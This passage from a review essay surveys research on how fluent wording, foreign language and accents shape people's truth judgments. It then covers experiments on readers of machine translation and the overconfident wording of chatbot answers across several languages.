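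Participants then judged statements they couldn't know the answers to. They called easy-to-read statements true more often after the ordinary training, and hard-to-read ones true more often after the reversed training. In a further experiment, participants who had learned to associate easy-to-read colours with false statements also judged repeated statements more likely to be false. Silva and colleagues put the effects of contrast in one of these experiments at *d* = 1.09 to 1.65, many times the effect that Reber and Schwarz found. The training may have taught participants to attend to the colours, so these figures are a poor guide to how much legibility matters to an untrained reader.

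Scholl and colleagues see a problem with the training. Most people know that a day has 24 hours, so participants could answer correctly without relying on ease of reading. In their own experiments, the researchers used only true statements that were hard to judge, and they rigged the feedback. In the first, 88 students judged 56 statements, some easy to read and some hard to read. In half the conditions, the feedback made it look as if the easy-to-read statements were always true and the hard-to-read ones always false. In the other half, the feedback was unrelated to legibility. Over five experiments, participants relied on legibility more when doing so had led to answers marked correct, and less when it had led to answers marked wrong.

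Silva and colleagues repeated Unkelbach's reversed training with 45 students, using colour for some and repetition for others. Students learned less readily to treat repetition as a sign of falsehood than to treat easy-to-read colour as one. In a second experiment, the final test varied both colour and repetition, and students who had learned to distrust legible print did not distrust repeated statements as well. Unkelbach had found that the distrust did carry over, but he had not let participants compare the two kinds of ease side by side. Silva and colleagues suggest that one training session can't easily outweigh a lifetime in which repeated claims were mostly true.

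People can learn that ease of reading is a bad guide to truth, but participants in these experiments had unusual help, because they were told whether they were right immediately after each answer, dozens of times in one sitting. Someone who reads a clinic's translated leaflet may never find out that it was wrong, or may find out only weeks later, when she no longer remembers how easy it was to read.

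### When fluency carries no information

Bayes' rule shows how much weight fluency deserves. Take an imaginary language in which a model writes 100 texts and 80 of them are right. Suppose that 95% of the right texts read fluently but only 30% of the wrong ones do, because in this language the model's errors tend to come with clumsy wording. That gives 76 fluent texts that are right and 6 that are wrong, so a fluent text is right 93% of the time:

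$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.80}{0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.76}{0.82} \approx 0.93$$

Only 4 of the 18 clumsy texts (22%) are right. A reader who believes smooth texts and doubts clumsy ones will do well here.

Now suppose the developers improve the model's prose without making it more accurate, so that 95% of the wrong texts read fluently too. A fluent text is now right 80% of the time, the same as a text picked at random, so fluency is no longer evidence that a text is right. The model makes no more errors than before, but the reader has lost the means of spotting most of them.

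The rule is easier to apply in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{fluent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{fluent})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{fluent}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly fluency counts in a text's favour. It was 0.95/0.30, or 3.17, before the developers improved the prose, and 1 afterwards. Suppose a reader has learned to give fluency a weight of 3.17 and then turns to a language in which the model is right only half the time. If she knows this, she starts with odds of 1 to 1 that a text is right, and raises them to 3.17 to 1, or 76%, when she sees that it is fluent. If wrong texts in that language are as fluent as right ones, the correct figure is 50%. If she instead carries over the old accuracy rate of 80%, she will be 93% sure.

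Reber and Unkelbach use the same rule to argue that trusting ease is reasonable. Their main calculation assumes that repetition makes true and false statements equally easy. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the chance that an easy statement is true equals the share of true statements among all those the person has met. They think this share is well above half, because people mostly say what they believe and studies have found few errors in encyclopaedias. Trusting ease is therefore right more often than not, which is their test of whether a belief is justified. But a cue can pass that test while carrying no information, as fluency does in the example after the developers improve the prose.

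The reverse can also happen. One of the paper's reviewers considered every statement someone could make and supposed that only one in 1,000 is true. If a third of the true statements are fluent and only one in 1,000 of the false ones is, a fluent statement has about a 25% chance of being true. That is 250 times the chance for statements overall, but most fluent statements are still false.

Reber and Unkelbach also give reasons why true statements might be easier to process than false ones. The Great Pyramid has one correct height and many wrong ones, so people should see the correct figure more often. Statements that fit together are easier to process than ones that clash, and statements that clash can't all be true. These are good reasons to expect some link between truth and ease in what people tell each other, but they have little to do with grammar. If a well-formed sentence gives the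 wrong dose of a medicine, it will seem wrong only to a reader who knows something about the medicine.

### Judging truth in a second language

Many people use models in a second language, sometimes because they know the models are better in English. For these readers, even excellent prose takes effort. If ease of reading makes a statement seem true, the same claim should seem a little less true to them in a second language than in their first.

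*People are worse at detecting fake news in their foreign language* (Muda, Pennycook and colleagues, 2023) reports two preregistered experiments in which a total of 570 proficient bilinguals judged true and false headlines in their native language and in a foreign one. In both experiments, they found false headlines more believable in the foreign language. They found true headlines less believable in the foreign language in the first experiment, which used international news, and about equally believable in both languages in the second, which used more local news.

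Muda and colleagues analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which separates errors caused by a general tendency to say "true" from errors caused by difficulty telling true from false. Participants were worse at telling true from false in the foreign language, and a change in their general tendency to say "true" did not account for the errors. The loss was no smaller among people who did well on tests of cognitive reflection, which measure whether someone questions an answer that comes to mind quickly.

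*Language does not modulate fake news credibility, but emotion does* (2020) reports another two experiments, in which university students found fake news stories equally credible in their native language and in a foreign one. The statistical analysis favoured no difference over a difference. The researchers had thought that a foreign language might make people more analytical and so less credulous. Because they compared belief in fake stories, the result bears on Muda and colleagues' finding about false headlines, but it doesn't show how well the students could tell true stories from false ones. It is a reason to wait for more studies before treating the rise in belief as general.

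Repeating a statement can make it seem truer in a foreign language too. Nadarevic, Plier and colleagues (2018), in *Foreign language reduces the longevity of the repetition-based truth effect*, tested Hungarian speakers and then German speakers, with English as the foreign language. When people saw a statement twice in one session, repetition made it seem truer by about as much in English as in their own language. After two weeks, the effect had shrunk more in English. Nadarevic and colleagues think this is because people forget the meaning of foreign-language statements faster.

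Repeating a claim can make people believe it more even when the repetition is in another language. Navarrete (2024), in *Illusory truth effect across languages and scripts*, reports two experiments, one with 80 Italian speakers and one with 66 Greek speakers, all of whom also knew English. Participants read 60 trivia statements in English, did some arithmetic, and then rated the truth of those 60 statements and 60 new ones. Some of the repeated statements now appeared in Italian or Greek. Participants responded faster when the language stayed the same, which suggests that those statements were easier to process. But repetition raised belief by about as much when the language changed, even when the alphabet changed from Latin to Greek.

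If ease of reading alone made statements seem true, the statements that got faster responses should have seemed truer, and they didn't. Navarrete prefers an explanation by Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in which reading a statement strengthens the links between the ideas it mentions. Someone who has read in English that a bacterium causes leprosy has already connected the two ideas when she reads the claim in Greek. She may still feel some ease, but it comes from the meaning rather than the words. A false claim that someone reads on an English website may therefore seem more plausible when a chatbot repeats it in her own language.

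Changing languages may matter more for claims that contradict something a person has read. In *The Illusion of Falseness*, a May 2026 poster, Saraiva, Félix and Garrido studied how a statement can seem less true because it contradicts an earlier one, a counterpart of the illusory truth effect. The illusion of falseness was stronger when people switched from their first language to their second than in the other direction. Saraiva and colleagues suggest that switching to a second language makes reading less fluent, so the new statement feels less true. People may also remember what they read in their first language better and so notice more contradictions. Nadarevic and colleagues' results over two weeks make that plausible, and comparing the two directions of switching can't rule it out.

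### The dispute over foreign accents

Accents offer another way to test the theory, because the same sentence can come from a speaker who is easy to understand or from one who is harder to understand. In 2010, Lev-Ari and Keysar reported that people believe trivia less when they hear it in a foreign accent. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) describes the experiments. Native English speakers heard 45 statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", from three native speakers, three speakers with a mild foreign accent and three with a heavy one. The listeners marked how true each statement seemed on a 14-centimetre line, and gave lower ratings to statements from the foreign speakers.

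Prejudice could also explain why listeners believed accented speakers less. Lev-Ari and Keysar tried to rule this out by telling listeners that the speakers were only reading statements supplied by a native speaker, so there was no reason to doubt the speakers' own knowledge. They concluded that listeners had mistaken the difficulty of the speech for a sign that the claims were false. In 2021, Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found the same difference for Polish-accented English. The difference shrank when listeners had heard the accent beforehand, which would be expected if difficulty was the cause, because people quickly get used to an accent.

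Other researchers could not reproduce the finding. Souza and Markman first added white noise or a babble of voices to recorded statements, which made the statements harder to hear but did not affect how true they seemed. They then repeated the original study with Brazilian and Korean speakers of English and found no effect of accent. Stocker also found no effect in Switzerland, with French and Swiss-German listeners and four accents. The noise result is particularly hard to explain if difficulty lowers belief, because noise makes speech harder to follow without giving the listener any information about the speaker.

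Lorenzoni and colleagues tested accent and repetition together. They recorded 20 native Italian speakers and 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries saying 80 statements of little-known facts in Italian. Sixty native Italian listeners heard either only native voices or only foreign ones, so that nobody would compare the two directly. Each listener heard 40 statements, did arithmetic for five minutes, and then rated the truth of those 40 and 40 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

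| Speakers | New statements | Repeated statements | Gain from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native accent | 3.58 | 4.17 | 0.59 |
| Foreign accent | 3.50 | 4.15 | 0.65 |

Repetition raised ratings by about six tenths of a point for both groups. Accent made almost no difference, and Lorenzoni and colleagues conclude that the theory of ease can't account for their results. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the listeners did not find the foreign voices significantly harder to understand. They rated the clarity of the foreign voices at 5.07 out of 6, against 5.30 for the native ones, even though the foreign recordings were about a quarter longer. If the accents barely made listening harder, the theory predicts almost no loss of belief. With only 60 listeners split between two groups, the experiment could also have missed a small effect.

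The rival explanation is that an accent identifies the speaker as an outsider and brings stereotypes to mind. Lorenzoni and colleagues asked a separate group of 109 people to rate the voices, and they rated the foreign speakers lower on 8 of 11 traits, including competence, honesty and trustworthiness. But these ratings didn't predict which statements the listeners believed. In an earlier study by the same group, people read statements and were told only whether the speaker was native or foreign. They rated the foreign speaker's statements as truer, perhaps because they assumed that a foreigner knows things they don't. If stereotypes and the effort of understanding an accent lower belief while leniency toward foreigners raises it, these effects could cancel out, and results would vary between studies depending on which was stronger.

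It is also hard to separate difficulty from prejudice, because prejudice can make speech seem difficult. Shum, Tse and Wright (2026), in *Comprehension under threat*, analysed ratings from 691 native Cantonese-speaking students in Hong Kong, each of whom heard eight people read the same short passage. Students who felt more threatened by Mainland Chinese people rated Mainlanders' Cantonese as more strongly accented and harder to understand. The students did not judge whether anything was true, and the data can't show that feeling threatened caused the difference. But the study shows that a listener's report of difficulty partly reflects what she thinks of the speaker, so finding that "difficult" speakers are less credible doesn't settle whether difficulty or prejudice is responsible.

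Research on lie detection has the same difficulty. *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception* reviews studies in which people tend to assume that native speakers are telling the truth and that second-language speakers are lying. People are also often less accurate at judging whether second-language speakers are lying. Speaking a second language takes more effort, so even honest speakers may give less detail and answer more slowly, which listeners can mistake for signs of lying.

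Stilted machine-written prose might be like an accent, since it is harder to read and also shows where the text comes from. If readers trust it less, that may be because they recognise it as the work of a machine that doesn't know their language well, rather than because it takes more effort to read.

### Why harder reading doesn't bring more doubt

Muda and colleagues found that participants reading in a second language were less discerning and more willing to believe false information. The simple form of fluency theory predicts that they would be more sceptical.

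The two don't strictly contradict each other, because scepticism and discernment are separate. A reader could lower her rating of every headline by the same amount and still tell true from false as well as before. But simple fluency theory predicts lower ratings across the board, and Muda and colleagues found that ratings of false headlines rose. Something else must be affecting the ratings, and there are several possible explanations.

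One explanation is that people need spare attention to notice that a claim is wrong. A reader who has to work at the language may have less attention left to recall what she knows about the minister in the headline or to notice that the dates don't fit. Readers then miss false claims more often. This fits the rise in belief in false headlines, but it does not by itself explain why true international headlines lost credibility in the first experiment.

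Another possibility is that ease becomes less informative in a second language. In her own language, a reader easily takes in a claim that fits what she knows and hesitates over one that doesn't. Silva and colleagues note that people respond faster to true statements than to false ones. In a second language, everything takes some effort, and a slight hesitation over a false claim might be hard to distinguish from hesitations over vocabulary. In terms of Bayes' rule, her feeling of ease would have a likelihood ratio closer to 1. Her ratings of true and false headlines should then move closer together, as readers' ratings did in the first experiment. To test this, researchers would need to measure how easy each headline felt in each language, as well as how true it seemed.

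*Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* makes a related proposal, that people sometimes make better decisions in a foreign language because they have different access to their metacognition, meaning their sense of how their own thinking is going. Earlier explanations attributed the effect to weaker emotions, but in most studies a drop in emotion did not predict the change in decisions. The proposal fits Muda and colleagues' results, but it is so general that it could fit either better or worse judgment.

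Expectations may also matter. A second-language reader expects some difficulty and can blame it on her own vocabulary, in which case it gives her no reason to doubt the claim. A chatbot that answers in unusually clear, simple English could then surprise her with its ease and gain more credibility with her than with a native speaker. None of these studies tested that.

If Muda and colleagues' finding holds for chatbots, people who speak a language that models handle poorly must choose between worse answers in their own language and better answers in English that they are worse at judging. The safer choice depends on whether the model's extra errors or the reader's weaker judgment does more harm. English is probably safer with a model whose error rate doubles in other languages, but the reader's own language may be better with the best models in widely spoken languages, where the difference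 in accuracy has almost vanished.

### From trivia to machine-written answers

Experimenters choose trivia statements that participants can't verify from memory, and people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. In both cases, readers have little to judge by except ease of reading, tone and source, so ease should influence them more than it would if they knew the subject.

In other ways the resemblance is weak. Except for the one on rhyming sayings, the experiments on ease didn't vary the wording, so they don't measure how much more people believe a well-written text than a clumsy one. The experiments on print colour offer the closest thing to a rough guess, and the effect there is small unless people have had training or a surprise. Repetition has a much larger effect, but it is unrelated to prose quality, so it isn't a sound estimate of how far good writing misleads.

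A trivia statement also stands alone, while a chatbot's answer may run to several paragraphs, with reasons and examples. A careful reader has more chances to notice a contradiction in a longer answer, but if the answer is consistent, it may seem more convincing than any single sentence could. Phrasing can also make an answer sound confident or unsure without making it any less grammatical.

Participants in these studies also had nothing to lose by rating "Osorno is in Chile" half a point higher. A patient deciding whether to stop taking a medicine has reason to ask a pharmacist. High stakes might make people more careful, as judging accuracy at first reading did in Bell and colleagues' second experiment.

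The repetition results apply more directly when readers see the same claim from a model more than once. This can happen when a chatbot gives the same false answer each time someone asks, or when a health department copies one mistranslated sentence onto several pages. Hassan and Barber's results suggest that the first repetition causes most of the increase in belief, and Navarrete's suggest that reading the claim in another language the second time would not prevent it.

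## Experiments with readers of machine translation

Unlike most of the psychologists, researchers who study machine translation vary the wording of what people read. They show people translations that read well or badly and are right or wrong, then record how people judge and use them. Most of these readers see English output and know little or nothing of the source language.

### Clumsy and misleading translations

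Martindale and Carpuat knew of no earlier research on how far users trust machine translation. For their 2018 pilot study, they recruited American adults online and showed each person five passages of machine-translated news. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the translation and in the system as a whole, and answered a comprehension question. They then saw a human translation of the passage and reported their trust again.

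Only the fourth passage differed between groups. Each group saw a different translation of the same news text, which was either another good one, a clumsy one or a misleading one. After the researchers excluded careless or confused respondents, 89 people remained, with 29 in the good group, 32 in the clumsy group and 28 in the misleading group. The researchers kept people in the misleading group only if their answer to the comprehension question matched the wrong meaning in the machine translation, so all 28 had been misled by the time they saw the human version.

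The clumsy translation lowered readers' trust in the system more than the misleading one did. Among readers of the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, almost nine tenths of a standard deviation, and recovered as soon as they read another good translation. In the misleading group, it fell by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the control group. Seeing the human translation didn't lower that group's trust in the misleading translation itself, which went from 3.00 to 3.11. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading translation to do more damage, because in an earlier experiment on face recognition, people had lost more trust in a system after accepting its wrong answer than after rejecting it.

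The researchers didn't repeat the comprehension question after showing the human translation, so we don't know whether these readers noticed that the two versions disagreed. Some may have missed the contradiction, and others may have seen it and not cared much.

Each group also saw only one passage of its kind. With about 30 people per group, the experiment can show how readers respond to those particular passages, but not how they respond to clumsy or misleading translations in general. Adding more people wouldn't change that. A single text can matter a lot. Annotators had rated the third passage fluent and accurate, yet trust fell in all three groups when people read it, apparently because they found it hard to follow. The clumsy passage had lost some of the meaning as well as being badly written, and half of the people who had understood every other passage got its comprehension question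 wrong. The groups also had different views of machine translation beforehand. In the group that saw the misleading passage, 57% had a positive view, compared with 31% in the group that saw the clumsy one.

Martindale and Carpuat took their passages from systems entered in a 2016 translation competition and counted 434 misleading segments among 43,911, or 0.99%. That figure is now only of historical interest, because it dates from just before neural systems became dominant, and Martindale and colleagues found this kind of error more often in neural systems.

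### What makes a translation believable

Martindale, Duh and Carpuat (2021) used far more text in *Machine Translation Believability*. They define believability as how likely a translation seems to match the meaning of its source, as judged by a reader who can't understand the source. In their study, 63 professional translators rated neural translations of TED talks from Arabic, Farsi and Korean into English, with 1,976 segments for each language. The translators scored each segment for fluency and believability from the English alone, then looked at the source and scored adequacy.

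Fluency and believability correlated at 0.94. About 93% of the fluent segments were believable, compared with 10% of the disfluent ones. Believability and adequacy correlated at 0.73, so the translators' guesses were quite useful.

One line in the test set is about a film called "Sputnik", whose negative escaped a fire because it was downtown. One system mistranslated the line as a grammatical sentence about an interactive film, and raters found it believable. Another translation kept the facts but was in broken English ("didn't look, never touched"), and raters did not believe it. A reader who judges by the quality of the English would trust the inaccurate translation more.

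About a fifth of the inadequate segments were believable, ranging from 19% for Farsi to 26% for Arabic. These figures don't measure how often the systems made serious errors, because a segment counted as inadequate if it scored below the raters' own average. Roughly half of all segments would be inadequate by that definition, however good the system was. The researchers had also chosen systems trained on the wrong kind of text to get plenty of bad output.

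When ratings of fluency and believability differed, it was usually because the content was absurd. Raters did not believe a sentence in which someone's son is a vending machine, however well-formed it was. Absurdity also revealed the error in the Armenian hospital instructions, which mentioned an anti-tank missile.

The correlation of 0.94 may be higher than it would be for ordinary readers. The same person scored fluency and believability for the same segment in one sitting, which tends to make the two scores more alike. Professional translators also know how translations go wrong, and can sometimes recognize a foreign idiom behind an odd phrase.

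### Conversations through a translator

People in a conversation can judge whether a reply makes sense, as well as how well it is written. Robertson and Díaz (2022), in *Understanding and Being Understood*, studied 19 text chats in which pairs of people acted out a dispute between a tenant and a landlord, a discussion between a cleaner and a client, or an interview with a nanny. One person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo, a Nigerian language with very little training data. The mid-2021 version of Google Translate translated every message, and neither person saw the other's original words. Afterwards, the researchers showed participants the transcript with the source messages and asked what they had understood.

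Participants took fluent messages and a smooth exchange as signs that the translations were accurate, and they were usually right. But in one chat, a parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had experience with allergies and EpiPen training. The man playing the nanny took the Igbo version to mean that the child was stubborn, and replied that he could handle the children. The parent read this as an answer about the allergy and moved on. At the start of his interview, the man said he had understood everything.

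Each person had a sentence that read well and fitted the conversation, and each reply made the other person more confident. Of the 628 messages, 236 caused some misunderstanding or needed correction by a bilingual participant. Robertson and Díaz found few cases where someone wrongly believed they had understood, but they could count only those that came up in the interviews. When participants noticed a problem, they most often ignored the confusing part (60 times), and less often guessed (21 times) or asked for clarification (20 times). If the resulting reply was vague enough to fit, the other person took it as proof that they had been understood.

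Fluent errors also changed what people thought of each other. A man playing a landlord blamed the software when Igbo words were left untranslated in an English message. Later, his tenant politely asked when someone could fix the ceiling, but the translation he received contained the words "please hurry up". He was surprised and took this as the tenant's own tone, since the sentence was good English and gave him no reason to suspect the software.

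Readers of longer texts can also fail to notice that a machine translated them. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026) reports interviews with people who had read literary translations by language models. Several said the translations lacked the signs they associate with AI writing, and one said they would have had "no inkling" of the book's origin if it had been on a shelf among others. People who often used AI were no better at recognising its translations. Readers in the study still preferred the human translations, so they could tell that one text was better than another even when they couldn't tell whether a person or a model had produced it.

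The chats are among the few experiments in which people read machine output in a smaller language. Igbo and Farsi speakers put up with more errors than the others because they had seen bad translations in their languages before. Robertson and Díaz did not test whether these low expectations make a fluent translation more convincing. They had four Igbo chats and five in each of the other languages, which was enough to describe how misunderstandings happen but too few to compare languages reliably.

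### The museum experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested whether readers notice wrong translations and whether they act on them. They ran the experiment at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and had usable data from 452 visitors. Of these, 63 knew no Spanish, 353 knew some and 36 were highly proficient.

Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the museum to find something she had lost. In each of four rounds, they read a short message from her in Spanish, with an English translation beside it. They marked the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant, and rated their confidence in that choice. The software then showed them whether they had chosen correctly. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors.

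The researchers randomly assigned each visitor to one of three kinds of error:

- Clumsy English that did not affect the choice of picture, such as "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol", where the Spanish had "tree".
- A wrong meaning that did not affect the choice.
- A wrong meaning that pointed to the wrong picture.

Some sentences were used for both kinds of wrong meaning, with different pictures. For example, the Spanish "Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas", which means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages", was translated as "Write letters and signs of many languages." The right picture showed a floor covered in characters. One group also saw a picture of a girl looking at a newspaper on a screen, so the mistake was unlikely to matter. Another group instead saw a wall of sticky notes about favourite foreign words, where a visitor might well write something.

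The results depended heavily on how much Spanish people knew.

| Reader's Spanish | Number of readers | Noticed clumsy English | Noticed wrong meaning | Chose worse when the error pointed to the wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No | Yes |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No | Yes |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes | No |

"Noticed" here means that the group rated the faulty translations significantly lower than the correct ones. In Xiao and colleagues' model, a misleading error lowers the log-odds of choosing correctly by 2.18, which cuts the odds to about a ninth. Someone who would otherwise be right nine times in ten would be right about half the time, although the effect varied with knowledge of Spanish.

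People who knew some Spanish are the most worrying group. They could tell when a sentence was badly written, which takes no Spanish, but their Spanish didn't keep them from being misled when the meaning was wrong. This is also the best-supported result in the study because of the group's size.

Visitors who knew more Spanish were more confident in their choices. The kind of translation error made no detectable difference to confidence, so people whose translation led them to the wrong picture were about as confident as people whose translation had a harmless error.

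At the end, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.81 after clumsy English, 2.90 after errors that led to the wrong picture and 3.00 after harmless errors of meaning. The two lower averages differed significantly from the highest, but not from each other. Clumsy English thus put visitors off about as much as errors that made them choose the wrong picture, even though it didn't affect their choice. The direction matches the 2018 result, but the differences are tiny. Everyone had just seen a correct translation before answering, and in the 2018 study a single good translation was enough to restore trust. No group saw only correct translations, so the experiment can't show how much any error lowered willingness.

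The researchers created the errors by prompting language models and by altering the Spanish, and the three types of error are not fully distinct. One item in the clumsy group, "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book", is acceptable English with the wrong meaning, since the Spanish describes thoughts about a book on a sticky note. One of the harmless errors of meaning, "I listened to the babbles of a little baby", omits only that the baby is a girl, so a reader who marked it as correct was barely misled. The errors that pointed to the wrong picture are clearer, such as "history" for "story" and "girls in glasses" for "small screens". The results on readers' decisions are therefore more reliable than those on whether readers noticed harmless errors.

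The finding that highly proficient readers caught everything is also less certain than it looks, because there were only 36 of them. Museum visitors who volunteer for a language study may read more carefully than most people, and nothing was at stake for them. All the translations were from Spanish into English, and many Americans can recognise some words in both languages.

### Relying on a translation without believing it

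How well a translation read did not seem to determine whether the visitors without Spanish trusted it. They apparently did not become suspicious of "hanging from the aol", although native English speakers had noticed such errors from the English alone when the researchers pretested the sentences. They did not seem to trust the translations in general either, since readers with less Spanish tended to rate them lower and were less confident in their choices. Xiao and colleagues therefore attribute these visitors' overreliance to the lack of any way to check the output, rather than to confidence in it.

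This seriously challenges the simple view that fluency misleads by persuading readers. Someone who knows no Spanish and has to choose between two pictures does better to follow even a doubtful translation than to guess. Visitors who lost points because of misleading errors more often reported comparing the Spanish with the English, so they did try to check, but those who weren't proficient in Spanish still chose badly.

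The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only about 20 of the visitors who didn't know Spanish would have seen the clumsy sentences, two each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in their ratings. Visitors rated their confidence in their choice of picture, and a clumsy but harmless sentence still led to the right picture, so they had little reason to be less confident. They also had to choose one of the two pictures and could not decline or ask a Spanish speaker, so their choices don't show whether they believed what they read or just had no alternative.

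Readers may also explain away an oddity instead of seeing it as a fault in the translation. In one of Robertson and Díaz's chats, the software left the Tagalog for "okay" untranslated in an otherwise fluent message, and the English speaker supposed it was slang he was too old or too young to know. A museum visitor could likewise have thought "aol" was the name of an exhibit.

Unlike the museum visitors, the 45 participants in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) had an alternative to the machine translation. They heard French sentences and read English translations by Whisper, a speech recognition and translation system. In each of 16 passages, they could accept Whisper's translation of a sentence or spend points on a professional one. A separate language model then answered a question from the resulting text,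 so participants couldn't rely on their general knowledge.

Participants could earn up to 12 points per passage. Replacing a quarter of the sentences cut this to 9, and replacing all of them cut it to 0. A wrong final answer lost them 6 points. Eleven of the 16 passages had errors serious enough to cause a wrong answer, so someone who accepted every sentence would have finished with −6 points, while someone who replaced every sentence would have finished with 0. To do well, participants had to work out which sentences were wrong.

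People with intermediate or fluent French got better at this as they went along, but people with basic French replaced more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, and their scores drifted down. They had learned that the system was often wrong, but not which sentences it got wrong. This fits well with Xiao and colleagues' account, in which people who can't check a translation use another option if they have one, even wastefully. It fits less well with the idea that smooth English had made them trust the translations.

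However, these participants had more reason for distrust than people who use a good translator at home, because most passages contained a damaging error and participants found out soon after each decision whether they had been right. Han and colleagues also grouped participants partly by how well they had judged translation quality in a separate task, so the group labelled fluent was unsurprisingly good at judging translations. The basic group's average is hard to interpret because its 13 members had different kinds of help on screen.

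Even the people who improved relied mostly on surface signs. They did best with translations that looked incomplete or unnatural, and had the most trouble with errors tied to the subject of the passage. A more fluent system would have given them fewer of these signs to learn from.

Outside experiments, people tend to test a translator on things they already understand. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026) describes how users of Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media app, tried its built-in translation on codes and symbols whose meaning they knew, so they could see at once whether the output was right. The paper warns that such tests may give people a false idea of how translation works, and that users who don't know the other language may accept ordinary translations blindly. The worry is reasonable, but the evidence comes from users' posts, which don't show what the users later believed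 or did.

### When readers can compare the texts

If the problem is that readers can't check a translation, showing them a source they can read should solve it. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, with 306 people, nearly all native English speakers. Participants believed that a system was translating English text into Chinese and back. They saw the original English, the Chinese and the final English side by side, so they could compare the two English texts without knowing Chinese.

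In fact, the researchers had prepared all the output in advance. One version was a paraphrase by ChatGPT-4 meant to be easy to read. In the other, a researcher had restored content that the paraphrase had dropped or simplified. Both versions were fluent, so the experiment compares an easier text with a more faithful one. Some participants read simple stories, and others read passages from the *Meditations* of the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, in a nineteenth-century translation with sentences averaging 72 words. They rated the output's overall quality, compared with the original, from 1 to 7.

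| Source text | Easy version | Faithful version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 5.27 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | 5.21 | 5.23 |

Readers could easily follow the simple stories, and for these they preferred the faithful version to the easy one by more than half a point and also trusted the system more. For the *Meditations*, they rated the two versions the same, although the faithful one kept much more of the original. In the faithful version, 45% of the content words found in either the source or the output appeared in both, compared with 14% in the easy version. This measure is crude, because a good paraphrase of old-fashioned prose has to change many words, but the faithful version also did better on two other automatic measures.

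Readers did not prefer the easier version of the *Meditations*, though they would have if ease of reading had driven their judgment. They may have valued ease and accuracy about equally, or found the comparison too hard and called both versions "good" out of politeness. A single question about overall quality can't distinguish these explanations. The researchers also used only two texts for each kind of source, and the texts differed in period, subject and length as well as difficulty. They collected ratings of the easy and faithful versions at different times between August 2023 and February 2025, while people's expectations of AI were changing, rather than randomly assigning people to a version.

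Still, the result suggests that people who can read both texts can't always check one against the other. A patient given a consent form in two languages she knows may compare the appointment times accurately and still miss that a condition was lost from a long legal sentence. Readers in Mao and colleagues' experiment had the source in their own language, but for the difficult passages, their ratings reflected what the output had kept no more accurately than if they had never seen the source.

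## Experiments with chatbot users in several languages

Readers can notice how confident a chatbot's answer sounds as well as how fluent it is. "The capital of Kiribati is definitely Suva" and "I think the capital of Kiribati is Tarawa" are equally good English, but the first, which is wrong, sounds more certain. Linguists call such phrases epistemic markers. They include strengtheners, such as "definitely", which make a claim sound more certain, and weakeners, or hedges, such as "I think", which make it sound less certain.

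Good prose and confident wording are both some evidence of what a person knows. Learning to write a language well takes years, and most people who do have also read a good deal in it. People tend to save "definitely" for things they know, because it is embarrassing to say it and be wrong. A language model picks up the word from its training text, much as it picks up verb endings. Unless its developers train it to match its wording to its accuracy, it can produce good prose and confident wording without the knowledge they usually reflect in people.

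### Confident wording and wrong answers

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often language models word wrong answers confidently in several languages, and how often people act on that wording. They gave multiple-choice exam questions to three models from 2024, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The questions were in English or translated into French, German, Japanese or Mandarin. A prompt with worked examples led each model to add a phrase such as "I'm sure it's A" or "It could be D" to its answer.

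People with advanced knowledge of each language then rated how certain the phrases sounded, from 1 to 7. The researchers counted ratings of 6 or 7 as strong, 3 to 5 as moderate and 1 or 2 as weak. They used automatic classifiers to label the models' answers in the same way. The overconfidence rate is the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong:

$$\text{overconfidence rate} = p(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{strengthener})$$

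The second half of the study included 45 participants for each of French, German and Japanese, all bilingual in that language and English. Mandarin was left out because the models rarely produced weak markers in it. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Below each question, they saw only the opening words of an AI's response, such as "It is most likely", without the answer itself. They then chose either to use the AI's response or to look the answer up later.

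Rathi and colleagues define overreliance risk as the share of strongly worded answers that people chose to use, multiplied by the share that were wrong.

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on strengtheners (%) | 66.34 | 54.54 | 61.90 | 78.91 |
| Overconfidence rate, GPT-4o (%) | 11.26 | 15.97 | 15.42 | 14.85 |
| Overconfidence rate, Llama 3.1 70B (%) | 35.63 | 42.83 | 66.39 | 53.14 |
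| Overconfidence rate, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | 37.98 | 62.68 | 76.79 | 69.64 |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o (%) | 7.47 | 8.71 | 9.55 | 11.72 |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 70B (%) | 23.64 | 23.36 | 41.10 | 41.93 |
| Overreliance risk, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | 25.20 | 34.19 | 47.53 | 54.95 |

Out of 100 strongly worded answers from GPT-4o in Japanese, about 15 would be wrong (14.85%), and users would accept 78.91% of those, or about 12 (11.7% of all 100). In English, users would accept between 7 and 8 wrong answers out of 100.

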